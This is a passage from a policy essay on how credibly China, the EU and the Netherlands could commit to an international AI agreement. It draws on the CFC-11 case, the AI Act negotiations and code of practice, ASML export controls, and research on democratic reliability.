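A centralised state can lose track of its own companies, as a case from the ozone treaty shows. China told other governments it had stopped making CFCs well before its 2010 deadline. In 2018 scientists reported in *Nature* that emissions of CFC-11, a gas once common in insulating foam, had been rising again since about 2013. A second team used measuring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace about half or more of the increase to eastern China. Investigators from a campaign group phoned foam manufacturers there, and 18 companies said they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper and better.

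The Chinese government had probably not wanted this. It ordered inspections, and by 2019 emissions from the region had fallen back to roughly their earlier level. This looks like what Putnam calls involuntary defection, which a strong state corrected once others had exposed it. But exposing it took about five years and depended on the gas drifting across borders to South Korea, where it could be detected, whereas a training run leaves no such trace in the air.

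China's promises to buy American goods were much easier to check. In January 2020 it agreed to buy an extra $200 billion of them over two years, and American trade statistics recorded what it bought. The economist Chad Bown calculated that China bought only 58% of the total it had promised and none of the extra $200 billion. The pandemic and the grounding of Boeing's 737 Max were partly responsible. Still, the Chinese state owned many of the likely buyers, and its control over them did not produce the promised purchases.

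In one respect, Chinese labs are easier to examine than American ones. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so American government testers could measure the models' weaknesses without asking permission. Those tests can't show what a lab is training now, and foreigners may not always be able to run them. Chinese lab leaders told the Asia Society's researchers in July that no one in government had pressed them to stop releasing models openly, but the press reported at the time that officials were considering limits on exporting the best ones.

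### How the European Union approves a treaty

The EU can sign treaties in its own name. The Council, in which the 27 national governments vote, authorises talks, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, usually conducts them. The Council must then approve the result, and most of the important agreements also need the European Parliament's approval. Approval in the Council usually requires 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Any part that falls under foreign and security policy generally needs the support of all 27.

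When a treaty also covers powers that the member states have kept, each state has to ratify it too. In October 2016 Wallonia, a Belgian region of 3.6 million people, held up a trade agreement between Canada and the EU for about two weeks, because Belgium's national government could not sign without the region's consent.

An AI agreement might avoid this problem, because once the EU has common rules on a subject, its members can no longer make their own treaties that would affect those rules. The EU passed the AI Act in 2024, and that September the Commission signed a Council of Europe convention on AI and human rights for the whole EU. But member states remain responsible for their own national security, the AI Act doesn't cover military systems, and national governments decide on export licences. An agreement that combined limits on chips with promises about military AI would therefore still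 need the members' support. France, Finland and the Netherlands have already acted separately on AI by signing the Paris Call in their own names.

### How companies divided Europe over the AI Act

European governments have also adopted the arguments of their own AI companies. In the autumn of 2023, negotiators were close to agreeing on binding duties for developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Mistral, a new lab in Paris, and Aleph Alpha, in Heidelberg, warned that the duties would hold back European start-ups. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, helped Mistral. In November, France, Germany and Italy jointly proposed replacing the duties with codes of conduct that would at first carry no penalties.

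The three countries have about 47% of the EU's population, more than the 35% needed to block a law in the Council. But a blocking group must also include at least four governments, so they were one short. The Parliament, which also had to approve the final text, wanted binding rules. The compromise in December kept binding duties, made them lighter for many open models, and applied the strictest ones only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

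The start-ups Mistral and Aleph Alpha had influenced three governments but could not stop the act. Their later decisions weakened the case for protecting them as European alternatives to American AI. Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft in February 2024, a few weeks after the governments had approved the act. Later that year, Aleph Alpha stopped trying to compete with the largest labs and turned to helping other organisations use AI.

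In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice that developers can follow to show they comply with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it. xAI signed the chapter on safety and security but not those on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the act and created legal uncertainty.

Meta's refusal has less effect than its absence from the Paris Call, because Meta still has to obey the act. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, order a dangerous model off the European market and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. For Meta, that would have been almost $5 billion in 2024, compared with at most $1 million per violation of California's SB 53.

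In this respect, the EU can bind Meta more firmly than the US government currently can. But its power comes from the size of its market, so a lab could keep a model out of Europe and continue training it in the United States. The EU could credibly promise China that models sold in Europe have passed certain tests, but not that the world's leading labs would slow down, because almost none of them are European.

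European companies have kept trying to delay the act. In early July 2025 the heads of more than 40 of them, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the EU to suspend the act's main duties for two years. About a week later, Mistral nevertheless agreed to follow the code. The Commission at first ruled out any delay, but in November it proposed postponing the duties on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It said this was because the technical standards companies needed were not ready.

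The postponement became law on July 27, 2026, less than a week before many of those duties were due to begin. Some now start in December 2027 and others in August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Companies won delays of 12 to 16 months on that part of the act. The duties on general-purpose models, which matter much more for a safety agreement, stayed in place.

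A government that relied on European law would have reason to be disappointed, since the EU amended the act within two years of its taking effect. But that government would have had warning, because the Commission published its proposal eight months before the law changed, and the Parliament and the national governments debated it openly. Nvidia's customers in China had no such notice when customs officials stopped shipments of its H200 chips.

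### One dominant company in the Netherlands

The politics are simpler when one company dominates a country's industry. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, so a Dutch promise to restrict them depends on one firm, and the government can ask that firm what it will accept. Under American pressure, the Netherlands has withheld licences to sell these machines to China since 2019. In 2023 it began to require licences for some of ASML's older machines too. ASML objected that the restrictions would encourage China to build its own equipment, but it obeyed, even though China provided more than a third of its sales in 2024.

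The firm's size also gives it influence. When ASML suggested in early 2024 that it might expand abroad, mainly because of proposals to limit skilled immigration, the Dutch government promised €2.5 billion for housing, transport and training in the Eindhoven area, where the company is based. A government in this position knows whose consent it needs, but may have to pay a lot to get it. Other countries can also pressure such a government easily, because they know which company to threaten or court. The United States had further leverage over ASML because the company's machines contain American parts that fall under US export rules.

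### Whether democracies keep agreements better

Political scientists have studied for decades whether democracies keep their promises more reliably than autocracies. One argument in democracies' favour is that voters can punish a leader who breaks a promise. James Fearon suggested a version of this in 1994, that such "audience costs" make democratic leaders' threats more believable abroad. Another argument is that legislatures, courts and a free press make it harder to abandon a promise secretly.

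The evidence is divided, even for military alliances, which researchers have examined most closely. Brett Ashley Leeds's *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003) found that democracies were less likely than other states to violate an alliance when war came. Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch's *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies* (2004) found the opposite, arguing that power in a democracy passes between groups that want different things, so a new majority may not care about an old promise. The later work by Leeds, Mattes and Vogel weakens that explanation, because it found that such shifts in power made little difference in democracies.

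The disagreement arises partly because few wars have forced a country to choose whether to fight for an ally. Researchers also have to decide what counts as a violation, because alliance treaties often leave room for a country to stay out. Governments also choose what to sign, and George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom warned in 1996 that countries often comply with agreements because the agreements require little they would not have done anyway. If democracies are more careful about what they promise, they will look more reliable than they would be under an agreement that required real sacrifices.

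An agreement about money may be a closer comparison, since it affects companies every day. Beth Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, studied governments that had promised the International Monetary Fund not to restrict payments for ordinary trade. Countries with a strong rule of law were more likely to keep the promise, but being more democratic did not help. This fits the American and European cases quite well. Courts that protect a company from the government can also hold the government to a law it would rather ignore, although the TikTok ban shows that American courts don't always do so. Chinese companies and foreign governments that rely on Chinese law have little protection of this kind.

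Michaela Mattes and Mariana Rodríguez (2014), in *Autocracies and International Cooperation*, found that single-party autocracies cooperated with other countries more than military or personal dictatorships did. They reasoned that senior figures in a ruling party can restrain or replace its leader, which makes sudden reversals less likely.

China has a ruling party of that kind, but Xi has weakened those restraints, and in 2018 the legislature abolished the presidency's two-term limit. In the short run this may make a Chinese promise more stable, because Xi could still be in office after the next American president has left. But nobody outside the leadership knows who will succeed him, or whether that person would feel bound by an agreement that rested mainly on Xi's word.
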